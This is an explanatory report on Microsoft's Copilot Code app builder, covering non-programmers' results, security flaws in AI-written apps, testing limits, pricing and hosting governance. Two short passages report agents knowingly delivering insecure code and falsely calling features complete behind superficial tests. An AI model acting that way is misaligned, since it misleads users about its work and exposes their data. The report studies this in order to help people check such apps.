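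In October, Quickenden promised a hands-on post about Code. The nearest available test is of Copilot Cowork, the Copilot agent for whole tasks, which can also build apps. In September, Quickenden (2026, *Build Apps in Minutes with Copilot Cowork*) asked Cowork for an app that would show data from one of Microsoft's product roadmaps. Cowork set out a plan, asked a few questions, such as how much the first version should include, and had that version ready in about 10 minutes. But it had not connected the app to the roadmap's RSS feed, a file of a website's latest news that other programs can read. Quickenden approved the app's look and asked for the missing connection and some small additions. The finished app showed live data.

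Quickenden knew what an RSS feed was and that the app needed one. A beginner might have approved the same first version and found out weeks later that the app had not updated when the roadmap changed.

Both bloggers specialise in Microsoft's products. Their successes show that these tools can build a small app for someone who knows what to ask for, but are weak evidence that an accounts clerk could get the same result. The problems they had are more informative, because a beginner will probably run into any problem that a specialist does.

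### Non-programmers with other tools

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes someone much closer to Microsoft's intended user. One of its authors, a professor of primary-school studies who teaches children aged 6 to 11, wrote a specification in Romanian and gave it to AI Studio, Google's app-building tool. She then tested the app and worked through its bugs. AI Studio made significant mistakes, but she got the app she needed without expert help.

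One success cannot establish the case study's conclusion that almost anybody can vibe-code. She was already a skilled user of AI tools and an enthusiastic teacher of digital skills. She also had a written specification to test the app against, which someone who types a single sentence into Code does not have. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) describes earlier work in which clinicians with little or no coding experience showed "early promise" in making health apps, though with important caveats.

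*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) compares survey answers from non-developers, novice programmers and professionals. Non-developers agreed more strongly than professionals that vibe coding let them build software they could not have built otherwise. But they also reported more confusion about checking its quality than either of the other groups, and said they gave the AI less context. These differences were statistically significant, but they are based on what people said about their own work, and nobody tested the apps.

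Even students learning to program doubt that they can check an agent's work. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) studied 18 student projects, most of them web apps, in which agents such as Claude Code and Codex made 76 percent of the recorded changes. Sixty-one percent of the students believed they could instruct an agent to produce the result they wanted, but only 36 percent believed they could assess whether its code was correct. More than half did not think they could fix an error without help, and people who cannot program have even less reason for confidence.

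Some of the older evidence is out of date. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes a non-professional who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the chat, hoping the AI would fix the errors. Current coding agents run the program and read the error messages themselves, so users have to do this much less. The agents have more trouble with mistakes that produce no error message.

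According to *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026), people who do well in computer science tend to be better at vibe coding, as do people who write well. The link with writing partly supports Spataro's comparison of app building with writing a memo, but the link with computer science suggests that some knowledge of computing is still useful to people who never look at the code.

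Nobody yet knows how much beginners' results with vibe coding differ from experts'. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, used 144 sources to examine whom vibe coding is for, and found that 78 percent of them described it as something for novices or non-programmers. The review recorded which audience each source addressed but did not compare the two groups' results.

### Security flaws in working apps

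The most thorough evidence on finished apps is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), a study of flaws that an attacker could exploit. Fan works at Microsoft. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source apps that AI had written almost entirely, using either Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions. They then picked 200 at random from the 984 web apps in the collection that were live on the internet. AI agents searched the code for flaws and tried to confirm them. Two of the researchers reviewed each remaining suspected flaw and counted it only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it.

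The researchers found 1,186 flaws in the 200 apps and rated about two-thirds of them as high or critical severity. At least one flaw appeared in 182 of the apps (91 percent). The most common kind, which affected 64 percent of the apps, let people see or do things they should not have been able to. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large volume of customer information this way.

More than half of the flaws came from what Deng and colleagues call hidden security rules, which are precautions an app needs but the user's request does not mention, such as scrambling passwords before storing them. An experienced developer would ask for these precautions or notice that they were missing, but someone who has never programmed usually does not know they exist.

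Many of the trackers and calculators that Microsoft suggests for Code would be small, and small apps in the sample had fewer flaws. The 15 apps with 5,000 lines of code or fewer averaged about two flaws each, which is still enough to expose a customer list, while those with more than 20,000 lines averaged about twelve.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether stronger models or better instructions would help. They chose 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol from weakest to strongest, and ran each setup three times on every case.

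| Setup | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Terra with a short, non-expert prompt | 25.7% |
| Luna (weaker model), same prompt | 39.5% |
| Sol (stronger model), same prompt | 26.2% |
| Terra, prompt adds "write well-structured code" | 22.9% |
| Terra, prompt adds "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Terra, prompt adds "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Terra, harness includes extra security guidance | 11.9% |
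| Terra with a detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |

These percentages do not show how often a new app has a flaw, because the tests used only cases in which an agent had already gone wrong. A better model helped only up to a point, since moving from Luna to Terra made a large difference but moving from Terra to Sol made none. Adding three words about production to the prompt, which anyone can do, more than halved the rate of flaws. Detailed technical instructions made the results much worse, apparently because the agent followed them too literally and used less of its own judgement. In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway.

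In an earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70 percent of the agent-written code that worked correctly still had exploitable flaws. That benchmark used older models and different tasks, so the drop from 70 percent to about 26 percent does not show how much models have improved. The comparison of Luna, Terra and Sol is better evidence of improvement, although developers have released stronger models since.

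Code's shared apps should be less exposed than those in the sample, because they run on Microsoft's hosting service under the organisation's own access controls. But a colleague who has access to an app may still be able to do things they shouldn't. For example, if an expenses app hides the "approve" button from ordinary staff but the server never checks who sent an approval, an employee with some technical knowledge could approve their own claim.

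### What a live preview cannot show

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* points out that people can often easily judge a visible interface even if they could never have built it. A live preview is therefore a good way to check an app's layout, wording and buttons, but not its formulas, because it shows the result of a formula without showing how the program calculated it.

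Suppose a sales manager asks for a dashboard that shows the overall conversion rate, the share of leads (possible customers) who end up buying. The company has two markets, with these invented figures:

| Market | Leads | Sales | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| B | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Both | 110 | 15 | 13.6% |

Market A has 10 sales from 100 leads (10 percent), and market B has 5 sales from 10 leads (50 percent). The agent writes a formula that averages the two rates, so the dashboard shows 30 percent. The true combined rate is 15 sales from 110 leads, or 13.6 percent. The average is wrong because it gives market B's 10 leads as much weight as market A's 100.

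Nothing in the preview looks wrong. The rates for the separate markets are correct, and the overall rate of 30 percent is plausible because it lies between 10 and 50 percent. TypeScript raises no warning because the formula takes two numbers and returns one. If the manager plans for 1,000 new leads with the same mix of markets, they will expect 300 sales and get about 136.

Trying out the app may not reveal the mistake either. Many people would test the dashboard with round numbers, such as 100 leads in each market. Market A would then have 10 sales and market B would have 50, for a total of 60 sales from 200 leads, or 30 percent. The two methods agree whenever the markets have the same number of leads. Even an engineer could miss the error without knowing what the manager wanted, because 30 percent is a correct measure of how well the average market does.

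The manager can still catch the error without reading any code. If 30 percent of 110 leads had bought something, there would be 33 sales, and the company has only 15. But the manager would first have to doubt a number that looks fine.

Other mistakes appear only after a particular sequence of user actions. A tracker might save a new project correctly but lose its deadline the second time someone edits it. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) collects 200 real bugs of this kind, each from a different open-source web app. An AI agent taking the benchmark gets the code, the running app and a request that names only an area of the product. It has to work out how people use the app and what might go wrong, which is much more than someone does by glancing at a preview and trying two or three buttons.

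Security flaws can be even harder to see. One of the apps that Deng and colleagues examined had a sign-in page that looked up the user's email address but never checked the password. The agent had left a note in the code to add the check later, and nobody did. Anyone who knew a user's email address could sign in, but an owner who tested the page only with the right password would not notice. In another app, the code called an encryption function that does not exist. The program handled the error silently and continued without encryption.

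### Questions, tests, readable code and engineers

There are other checks besides a preview. Copilot can ask what the user means, an agent can test its own program, and people who understand code can read it. Microsoft documents some of these checks for Code, but all of them require something from the user.

| Check | What Microsoft's October post documents | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
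| Clarifying questions | Copilot asks them before it builds | Know the answers, and mention anything important that Copilot does not ask about |
| Automatic tests | No mention | Ask for tests, and supply results known to be right |
| Visible code | Users can open and edit it | Read it, or find someone who can |
| Review by engineers | Users can pass a project to an engineering team | Realise that the app needs a review, and find an engineer with time for it |

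A clarifying question is probably the best protection against the averaging mistake. If Copilot asked whether to count every market equally or every lead equally, the manager could answer at once. But it must first detect that the request has two meanings, and "overall conversion rate" looks clear. Users can lower the risk by including a small worked example in their first request, such as the 110 leads and 15 sales above.

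Automatic tests are small programs that run the app with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Agents can write them easily, but the tests can make an app seem more reliable than it is. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents sometimes called a feature complete when they had written only a placeholder or part of it. Some of their tests checked that the program accepted a setting, but not that the setting had any effect. One program, meant to build other software, passed all its tests but could at first build little beyond a simple C program. Fixing the missing features took about another week. The study concludes that the main difficulty with large programs was checking the code, not producing it.

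A test can also repeat the agent's mistake. If the agent wrongly calculates the overall rate by averaging the market rates, it will write a test that expects 30 percent, and the dashboard will pass. The manager needs to work out the correct answer, 13.6 percent, separately and supply it for the test.

Agents seem more useful when their only task is to look for mistakes. *PROBE* (2026) asked coding agents to hunt for bugs in existing software and compared the results with the bugs that the software's maintainers had fixed. The agents were more likely than the maintainers to find logical errors that make a program behave in subtly wrong ways, the kind of error a preview hides. A panel of AI reviewers judged that most of the agents' reports that matched no known fix were also real bugs. The agents were much worse at finding bugs that appear only in a particular environment, such as a certain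 operating system. These made up 0.7 percent of the agents' finds and 10.8 percent of the maintainers'.

A user of Code could therefore ask for a separate search for errors once the app seems finished. The wording of the request probably matters, since adding "review your changes" hardly reduced the security flaws in the experiment by Deng and colleagues. An agent searching for errors also cannot determine which conversion rate the manager meant unless the manager has said so.

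Visible code is useful mainly to people who can read it, and even they often don't read it thoroughly. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 110 people who use AI to write software. Only 25 percent said they read every line of the AI's code thoroughly before running it. Nearly all (99.1 percent) had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 70.7 percent had received code that was valid but logically wrong. The survey does not measure how often AI code fails, because a single bug in years of work is enough to count. More experienced respondents tended to read more carefully, but the link was modest.

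Someone who cannot read code can still have someone else inspect it. A colleague who knows a little programming could find the line that calculates the conversion rate and explain it in a few minutes. An AI assistant can also explain it, and the user can compare the explanation with what they meant.

Review by engineers is the strongest of these checks, and Microsoft lets users request it directly through a draft pull request on GitHub. Microsoft advises bringing engineers in as a project grows, but even a small app can do harm. For example, the only user of the dashboard with the wrong conversion rate might be the person who sets a whole region's budget.

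Engineers are also expensive. The typical app in Deng and colleagues' collection had about 8,250 lines of code in 100 files. At 400 lines an hour, an engineer would need more than 20 hours to read it all, and few companies would pay for that to check a tool that saves one employee two hours a month. A short review of the main formulas, and of who can see or change the data, would cost much less and catch some of the worst mistakes. The employee would still have to tell the engineer what the app should calculate.

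## Who can use Code and what it costs

In early December 2026, more than ten weeks after Microsoft announced Code, most employees still could not open it. Businesses could get it only through early access, and home users could get only a test version in two countries. Businesses pay for Code by use, on top of the licence for each employee.

### The release so far

The Frontier rollout on 21 October came about three weeks later than Microsoft had promised, and Microsoft did not say which countries the rollout covered. Millward reported in September that everyone else would get Code "in the coming weeks".

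At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft made Home and Copilot Managed Runtime generally available, so any customer with the right licence could use them. For Code, Microsoft only repeated its earlier promise, by then nearly eight weeks old, in the announcement reprinted in Releasebot's *Microsoft Copilot Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Companies could therefore host apps from Cowork or Copilot Studio on Copilot Managed Runtime before most of them could try Code.

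Home users could first try Code on 4 December, when a preview opened to Windows Insiders, Microsoft's testers, in the United States and Canada. Neither Giret nor Endicott, who covered the preview on 7 December, reported a general release.

The Italian technology site Punto Informatico covered the preview in *Copilot Code disponibile in anteprima per gli abbonati* when its readers could not yet join, and gave no date for Europe. According to the article, Code downloads about 300 MB of files when testers first open it. Testers can choose a model from Anthropic or OpenAI and decide how closely to supervise the agent: it can take guidance as it works, show a plan before it changes anything, or carry on with few interruptions.

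### Who has access

A company needs at least one Microsoft 365 Copilot licence to join Frontier, according to Microsoft. An administrator then turns the program on for the whole tenant, but Microsoft's *Get started with Frontier* explains that only employees with a Copilot licence get the new features. An employee with only an ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription therefore cannot use Code, even if the company has joined.

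The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Group | Access to Code | Licence | Region | Administrator's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business users in Frontier | Early access | Microsoft 365 Copilot, plus Copilot Credits | Unknown | Needed for both Frontier and spending |
| Business users outside Frontier | Not yet | Unknown | Unknown | Needed for spending; otherwise unknown |
| Premium and Pro subscribers in the Windows Insider preview | Preview | Premium or Pro | United States and Canada | Not needed |
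| Other Premium and Pro subscribers | Not yet | Premium or Pro | Unknown | Not needed |
| Free users | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Schools | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Governments | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Free users probably can't use Code for now, since both the Frontier program and the Windows preview require a paid plan. It is harder to guess whether schools and governments can use it. Some of them buy Copilot licences, but software companies often release new features later to these customers because they have stricter rules about data.

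Personal subscribers do not need an administrator's consent because a personal account does not belong to a company's tenant. An employee in Ohio could pay for Premium, join the preview and start building without waiting for their employer's approval. But the personal version has no access to the company's mail or meetings, so the employee would have to supply any work files manually. Many employers forbid copying customer lists or salary data into a personal account, and the company's administrators would have no control over the resulting app.

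### What the subscription covers

Microsoft charges businesses for Copilot in two ways. The licence has a fixed monthly price per employee and covers everyday use. More demanding features, including Cowork, Code and Autopilot, consume Copilot Credits (Asböck, 2026, *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model*). The licence includes Copilot Chat, Copilot inside the Office programs and Teams, Work IQ, and ready-made agents such as Researcher, according to a June notice from Microsoft that itelio reposted as *(Updated) Copilot Cowork generally available today*.

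Small and medium-sized companies can buy Copilot Business for up to 300 employees. Its plans cost $18 to $32 per user per month, according to *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (Millward, 2026). Larger companies buy a separate licence.

Microsoft said in its Ignite announcement that employees can make an Excel workbook or a PowerPoint deck in Copilot "without spinning a meter", but building an app in Code uses credits, which cost extra. A sales manager who needs a quote calculator could ask Copilot for a workbook at no extra charge, or use credits to have Code build an app. The app may well be worth the money if twenty people need the same prices, but a workbook is probably better for a calculation that one person does once a month.

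The fixed price also has limits. In late November, *Protect your wallet* (Niiranen, 2026) described a message in ordinary Copilot chat that offers to let licensed users continue with credits once they have used up their included quota. Niiranen attributes the change to the cost of running AI models. Conventional software is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to one more customer, whereas an AI model uses costly computing power every time it answers. Coding agents are especially expensive to run because they call the model again for each step and correction.

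### What a credit costs

In the August edition of its Copilot Credits Guide, Microsoft (2026) put the pay-as-you-go price at one US cent per credit. The price seems to have held since then. In November, *Copilot Spending Policies* (Heil, 2026) valued 4,000 credits at about $40, the same rate. Companies that buy a year's credits in advance get a discount, which is larger for larger purchases.

A credit costs one cent, but the price of an app can't be estimated without knowing how many credits it will use. Microsoft has published examples for Cowork. According to Millward, it estimates that 4,000 credits a month would pay for four weekly sessions of preparing for and following up on customer meetings, four of sorting an inbox, four reviews of a sales pipeline, two responses to requests for proposals, and one branded pitch deck. If "four weekly" means once a week for a month, those 15 jobs average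 about $2.70 each. None of them involves building an app, and writing and testing a program might take an agent far more steps than sorting an inbox.

The August guide came out before Code did. Niiranen counted 41 pages and 14 named workloads in the guide's late-November edition, up from 12 pages and 4 workloads about five months earlier. For a company budgeting for Code, the latest edition is a better source than an old quotation.

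### Why the administrator has to act first

The charge for Code depends on what employees do with it, whereas with a fixed subscription Microsoft knows in advance how much to charge and whom to bill. The customer's company therefore has to set a spending policy that names the account that will pay and limits how much employees may spend.

Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* explains how an administrator sets up billing. The administrator chooses either an Azure subscription, the account through which a company pays for Microsoft's cloud services, or credits the company has already bought. The administrator can then set monthly spending limits for the whole group and for each person, and choose who gets a warning email when spending nears the limit. These settings form a policy, and activating the first one unlocks the features that Microsoft bills by use.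 When written, the instructions covered only Cowork and the Work IQ API, which lets other programs use Work IQ. Microsoft added Code and Copilot Managed Runtime to the same billing system in September, Millward reported.

Two people may have to approve the use of Code. An AI administrator can meet the requirements for switching on Frontier and can write most of a spending policy, but only a global or billing administrator can choose how the company pays. One person probably does all of this in a firm of 30 people, but in a large company the global or billing administrator may work in another department and want to know what the apps are for.

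Other companies may have agreed to pay for Code without noticing. By default, a spending policy includes new services as Microsoft releases them. If a company set up a policy for Cowork in June and left this option on, the policy might also cover Code. Niiranen, who counted 14 services in one tenant's policy settings, considers it reckless to leave the option on. Niiranen is an independent adviser who gives talks on Microsoft licensing and benefits when customers worry about their bills, but turning the option off is sensible and free.

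Microsoft has also made the billing step automatic for some small companies. From 1 December, companies that buy Copilot Business, upgrade to it or add seats were due to get an Azure subscription and a spending policy already in place. Microsoft had originally planned to start on 2 November. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month. The reseller that manages the licences can change the limit, or set it to zero to switch off usage-based billing. The automatic setup saves customers a tedious procedure, but a small business can start running up charges without anyone there having decided to allow them.

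Employees not covered by any policy can use Copilot to ask the administrator for credits. Those who reach a limit can ask for more in the same way. Otherwise, they lose access to the metered services until the first of the next month.

### The monthly cost of an app with twenty users

Both building and using an app consume credits, according to jcgonzalezmartin. Each round of changes presumably adds to the cost of building, so a beginner who needs ten attempts to explain an overtime rule will tend to pay more than someone who writes it down clearly at the start. Extra checks, such as asking the agent to search the finished app for errors, also cost money, so a tight limit could discourage people from making them.

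There is also a charge for using an app, whereas opening a workbook costs nothing extra. A shared app runs on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft includes Copilot Managed Runtime among the services whose costs administrators can track and limit. Some apps will also call an AI model whenever someone uses them, for example to summarise a customer's latest emails. The blogger does not say how many credits a typical use takes, or whether they come out of the maker's allowance or the user's.

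Without those rates, nobody can calculate the monthly cost of an app with 20 users. But by Millward's figures, a small company with 20 users on the default Copilot Business limit of 4,000 credits each can spend at most 80,000 credits, or $800, a month on all metered Copilot services together. Licences for the 20 users cost another $360 to $640 a month.

The actual cost of one app could be far below that ceiling. The following example uses invented figures only to show the calculation. Suppose building the app takes 3,000 credits ($30), and 20 people each use it once a day for 20 working days a month, for a total of 400 uses a month.

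| Invented rate per use | Credits for 400 uses | Running cost per month | First month, including building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 credits | 2,000 | $20 | $50 |
| 50 credits | 20,000 | $200 | $230 |

At the higher rate, running the app for a month costs more than six times as much as building it, but that $200 is only $10 per person. If an hour of each person's time costs the company $30, the app covers its running cost once it saves each of them 20 minutes a month. Many useful apps would easily save that much time, but a dashboard that people open every morning out of habit might not.

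The monthly limit could cause more trouble than the price. If use counts against each user's allowance, a salesperson who uses all 4,000 credits on Cowork by the twentieth might be unable to open the team's quote calculator until the next month. Companies should find out how use is counted before they rely on an app for an important task.

### Early reports of spending

Code is too new for there to be good evidence of what customers spend on it. The most useful account of spending on Copilot comes from Chris Regan, managing partner of B&R Business Solutions, a New Jersey company that sells and manages Microsoft products. Regan told Millward in September that most of B&R's customers were staying within what their licences include. He said B&R was increasingly switching on pay-as-you-go services for people who use agents, and setting quotas to control the cost.

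Regan was surprised that some of the heaviest users of the agents were people the firm "would have never expected in a million years" to take to them. They would reach their quota a week into the month and then repeatedly ask for a higher one.

These remarks concern AI agents in general. Code had not reached Frontier customers when the article appeared, so none of these users had exhausted their quotas by building apps with it. Regan also has a financial stake, calling usage-based AI "definitely a new revenue stream for us". Still, the remarks are some evidence that enthusiasm for these tools extends beyond technical staff. They also suggest that a few employees can account for much of the spending, which makes average spending per employee a poor guide for a budget.

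Heil worries about the size of the default limits, which add up to $4,000 a month at a company with 100 users. That is the most the company can owe without raising a limit, and it will pay much less if its staff rarely use the metered features. But a manager who thinks of Copilot as a fixed expense may not have budgeted for even half that amount.

Large companies have probably had more time to get used to such bills. Microsoft said at Ignite that nearly 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies use Cowork. Cowork requires credits, so those companies must already have a way to pay for them. Microsoft did not say how many of those companies' employees use Cowork, and a company with a single pilot team might count as a user.

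### Who "any employee" is at present

An employee can use Code at work today if the company belongs to Frontier, has bought that employee a Copilot licence, and has included them in a spending policy with credits left. Based on July's sales figures, more than nine in ten of Microsoft's commercial subscribers would lack Code even if every company with paid seats joined Frontier, because they have no Copilot licence. The claim that any employee can build applications is therefore false for now, at least in terms of access.

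General availability would remove the Frontier requirement and could bring in millions of people at once. Customers would probably still need a Copilot licence and usage-based billing. Cowork still required both when it became generally available in June, and Microsoft prices Code in much the same way. A payroll clerk without a licence would then have to persuade an employer to pay at least $18 a month, plus credits, before finding out whether the overtime app works well.

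## Where the finished apps run and who controls them

If the payroll clerk gets a licence and the overtime app works, the clerk has to decide whether to keep the app on a laptop or publish it. That choice affects who else can use the app and how much work it takes to maintain.

### On one computer or on a server

The app needs very little when it runs on the clerk's own laptop, because nobody else can open it. But nobody can check an overtime total while the clerk is on holiday with the laptop, and if the disk fails, the clerk may lose both the app and the records. Giving a colleague a copy doesn't help much, because each copy then keeps its own list of hours.

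An app that several people use has to run on a server, a computer that stays on and answers requests from other computers. Someone normally has to rent the server, install security updates and make sure it can handle a whole department signing in at once. Copilot Managed Runtime, Microsoft's hosting service for these apps, takes over part of this work.

| What a shared app needs | Who provides it on Copilot Managed Runtime |
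|---|---|
| A server | Microsoft |
| A way to sign in | Microsoft, using the company's existing accounts |
| Access to data | The maker, within limits that the IT department sets |
| Updates to the app | The maker or an engineer |
| Someone responsible for the app | The company has to choose a person |

Microsoft can keep the server running, but it cannot decide which of the clerk's colleagues should investigate when an overtime total looks wrong.

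### Copilot Managed Runtime, part by part

The service entered public preview in September 2026, and Millward reported then that users could reach it from inside Code. Microsoft announced general availability on 17 November. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Managed Runtime is now generally available, with additional new preview features* (2026), the service was then "beginning to roll out to tenants", so some companies probably had to wait a little longer.

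Microsoft runs the servers and adds capacity when more people use an app, so the maker has no cloud services to configure. The app runs inside the tenant of the maker's company. Building, previewing and deploying are separate steps, so a maker can try out a change without releasing it to colleagues.

People sign in through Microsoft Entra, which stores a company's user accounts and verifies users' identities. Employees already use it to sign in to Outlook and Teams. Because Entra handles sign-in, the agent doesn't have to write its own sign-in page. This is an advantage, since one of the apps Deng and colleagues examined never checked the password. Also, once the IT department closes a former employee's Entra account, that person can no longer sign in to the company's apps.

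Entra identifies each user, but the company also needs rules about what that user may see. Apps reach company data through connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as SharePoint, where companies keep shared files and lists. The IT department decides which connectors, data and outside addresses an app may use. For example, it could let apps read SharePoint lists but stop them from sending the contents to a public website. Microsoft says the permissions on the data itself also apply.

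Git, the standard system for tracking changes to software, keeps the app's version history in a repository. It records what changed in the code, when, and who changed it. The maker can work on a new version while colleagues keep using the old one, then release the new one when it is ready. Niiranen (2026), in *One environment only*, calls the Git connection in Microsoft's older app-building tools slow and cumbersome, and finds that in Copilot Managed Runtime it simply works, as in other modern app builders. Companies that use GitHub Enterprise, the edition of GitHub for large organisations, can connect their own repositories and have engineers review changes as they do for other software.

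Git can restore earlier code but not lost records. If a faulty update deletes half of the month's overtime entries, going back to yesterday's version of the program won't recover them.

An app can keep its records in SharePoint or in Dataverse, the database behind Power Platform. In November Microsoft added a third choice, its data-analysis platform Fabric, as a preview for Frontier customers. Microsoft's example is a launch tracker that has to store the owner, date and latest status of each product launch.

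Choosing the right data store can be difficult for a beginner. Microsoft's *Migrate apps created from Power Apps Vibe* (2026), a guide for people who have to rebuild older apps in Cowork or Copilot Studio, warns that the agent may invent sample data if the prompt does not name the real source. The app would then show convincing data unrelated to the company. The October edition of the guide also said that rebuilt apps could not yet connect to Dataverse tables in a company's default environment, the shared area of Power Platform that every employee can use. Beside that warning, the published text still had a reminder to "confirm with engineering", so Microsoft was evidently still working out some details a few weeks before general availability.

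Administrators get a list of all published apps, from every building tool, in the Microsoft 365 admin center, where they already manage accounts and licences. Audit logs record activity in the apps. For apps made in Cowork and Copilot Studio, administrators can also block sharing by link, with guests from outside the company, or with whole groups, and can limit how many users an app can have.

The Fabric storage is still in preview, as is a set of tools that lets developers build Copilot Studio agents and workflows on their own computers. Code is one of several unfinished tools that supply the service with apps. In October, app building in Cowork was open only to Frontier customers, and app building in Copilot Studio was in public preview.

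### One app, from its maker to nobody

Suppose a marketing coordinator builds a launch tracker that other people will come to depend on. It reads a SharePoint list of launch dates, which the whole team can open, and a list of budgets, in which some entries are open only to managers. Microsoft (2026) described several stages of such an app's life in a notice to administrators, first published in September and updated in October. The notice concerns apps made in Cowork and Copilot Studio, so some details may differ for Code.

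When the coordinator starts to build, Microsoft automatically puts the work in an isolated personal environment instead of the shared one. The company's policies apply as soon as the app exists, and administrators can tighten or loosen the default settings. An early mistake is therefore unlikely to damage anyone else's app, but it could damage the team's data if the tracker can write to the real SharePoint lists. It is unclear from the notice whether a draft works with real records or a copy.

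The coordinator tries the tracker for a week, publishes it and sends it to eleven colleagues. The maker can keep an app personal or publish it across the organisation, as Quickenden noted of apps made in Cowork. Publishing also adds the tracker to the administrators' list. The notice mentions no approval step, so under a permissive policy the IT department may first learn of the tracker from that list.

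Some of the eleven colleagues may be unable to open the app. According to Microsoft's migration guide, the link to a Cowork app works for people in the organisation "who can use Microsoft 365 Copilot". It is unclear whether this includes people who have only the basic Copilot Chat. If it covers only people with paid seats, a maker in a typical company could share an app with only a small minority of colleagues. Makers share apps built in Copilot Studio with named people or groups instead.

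The budget list has three launches, at $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000 (invented figures), and one colleague, who is not a manager, has permission to see only the first two. If the tracker requests the list on this colleague's behalf, SharePoint correctly returns only those two rows. The tracker adds up the rows it receives, so the colleague sees a total budget of $80,000 while a manager sees $100,000, and neither gets a warning. Microsoft controls which rows the tracker receives, but what appears on the screen depends on the code the agent wrote. If the coordinator knows this can happen, they could ask for a message such as "some launches are hidden from you".

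It would be worse if the app fetched the list with the coordinator's permissions instead of the colleague's, because everyone who opened the tracker would then see whatever the coordinator can see. Microsoft says people need permission to see the underlying data, which implies that this should not happen. It is less clear what protects a copy. If the coordinator asks Code to load the budgets into the tracker's own storage to make it faster, the rules on the SharePoint list no longer apply to the copied figures, and someone has to set new ones.

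A month later the team wants a column for the advertising agency. The coordinator adds it in a new version while the published tracker stays live, checks the preview and releases the update. On a larger software project, developers would first move the new version to a test environment, a separate copy of the whole system with harmless data. In October Microsoft's guide said that apps from Cowork and Copilot Studio could not yet move to another environment for testing. A preview is probably enough for one extra column, but a button that deletes old launches would be safer to test in a separate environment.

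If the coordinator then takes a job elsewhere, the tracker does not disappear with the returned laptop, because it runs on Microsoft's servers. Its code is in a repository, and administrators can still find the app in their list. This is a large improvement on a spreadsheet full of home-made formulas on somebody's desktop. Microsoft's notice does not cover who inherits the personal environment, whether connections the coordinator set up keep working after the account closes, or whether anyone gets a message that the app has no owner.

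The tracker might run well for months in this state, until somebody renames a column in the SharePoint list and the launch dates vanish. A colleague with a Copilot licence could probably get Code to fix it within minutes, but only if the company has given them the right to edit the app. A company could avoid much of this by requiring two owners for every app with more than a few users, and a handover of apps whenever somebody leaves.

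Microsoft sometimes causes maintenance work as well. It is retiring Power Apps Vibe, an earlier tool for building apps from descriptions, and gave users access to their apps there only until 30 November 2026. Users could keep an app manually by downloading its code, attaching the file to a prompt and having an agent in Cowork or Copilot Studio rebuild it as closely as possible. Microsoft also planned an automated option for mid-October. The data stays where it was, but someone has to reconnect it, check the result and share the app again. Nobody was likely to do this for an app whose maker had left, even if colleagues used it every day.

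### The dispute over control

In response to worries about home-made apps, Microsoft says that a company's existing policies apply to them. The notice to administrators lists policies on connectors, data, security, compliance and sharing. Cunningham, who heads Copilot Studio and Power Platform at Microsoft, wrote in September that IT departments need controls as more people build apps.

Under this arrangement the IT department mostly sets rules in advance instead of judging each app. It can ban apps from combining customer records with a connector to an outside service, and that rule then applies to every app. A department of four people could not review 500 apps by hand. But a rule about connectors cannot detect that an app calculates overtime wrongly, or that two teams have built trackers with conflicting launch dates.

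Critics doubt that the controls settle who owns what employees make. Heil (2026), in *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport*, raises this question about Copilot Studio agents, some of which now have their own Microsoft 365 account and a place in the company's organisation chart. Heil writes that makers see a digital teammate, while administrators see a new actor whose access, data use, cost and behaviour somebody has to govern. A launch tracker does much less by itself than an agent, so it can do less harm unattended, but it is also easier to forget.

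Abandoned apps are already a familiar problem on Power Platform. According to Microsoft's *Agentic governance with Power Platform Admin in Cowork* (2026), administrators regularly have to identify apps that nobody has used in the past 30 days, which has traditionally meant moving between several admin pages and exporting data to Excel. They can now ask Cowork for a list and schedule regular reports. This should make it much easier to clear out unused apps, although a tool for the yearly budget will look unused in most months. It helps less with an app like the coordinator's tracker, which eleven people open every morning and nobody maintains. To find those apps, an administrator would have to compare the list of apps with the list of people who have left.

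Apps made with Code inherit the company's rules, including any mistakes in them. Suppose someone accidentally shared a folder of salary reviews with the entire company five years ago. The error may have done no harm because nobody knew where to look. If an employee now asks Code for a staffing dashboard, the app might draw on those reviews, and every check would pass because everyone is allowed to open the folder. The old setting is at fault, and ordinary Copilot searches can expose the reviews too, but an app adds to the risk by presenting the data on a convenient page that people pass around. Companies therefore have good reason to check what they have shared with everyone before they let employees publish apps.

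The IT department can also have too much control. Niiranen says that from 15 November each Power Platform user could create only one developer environment, a private space for trying things out, and needed a premium licence to use its features. Microsoft's stated reason is better governance, which Niiranen accepts as "technically true". But he thinks cost mattered too, because Microsoft had been paying for free environments and now wants people to build with Copilot and pay by use. Limiting what users can do by themselves does keep control central, but Niiranen leaves open whether it encourages employees to build anything. Under a strict policy, the payroll clerk could wait weeks for a connector to the timesheet system and may decide it is better to copy the hours by hand.

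### Hosting apps from any tool

Nearly all of these controls belong to the hosting service, not to Code. Niiranen thinks Microsoft's larger aim is to host apps made with any tool, although it presents the Code tab as its main way of making them.

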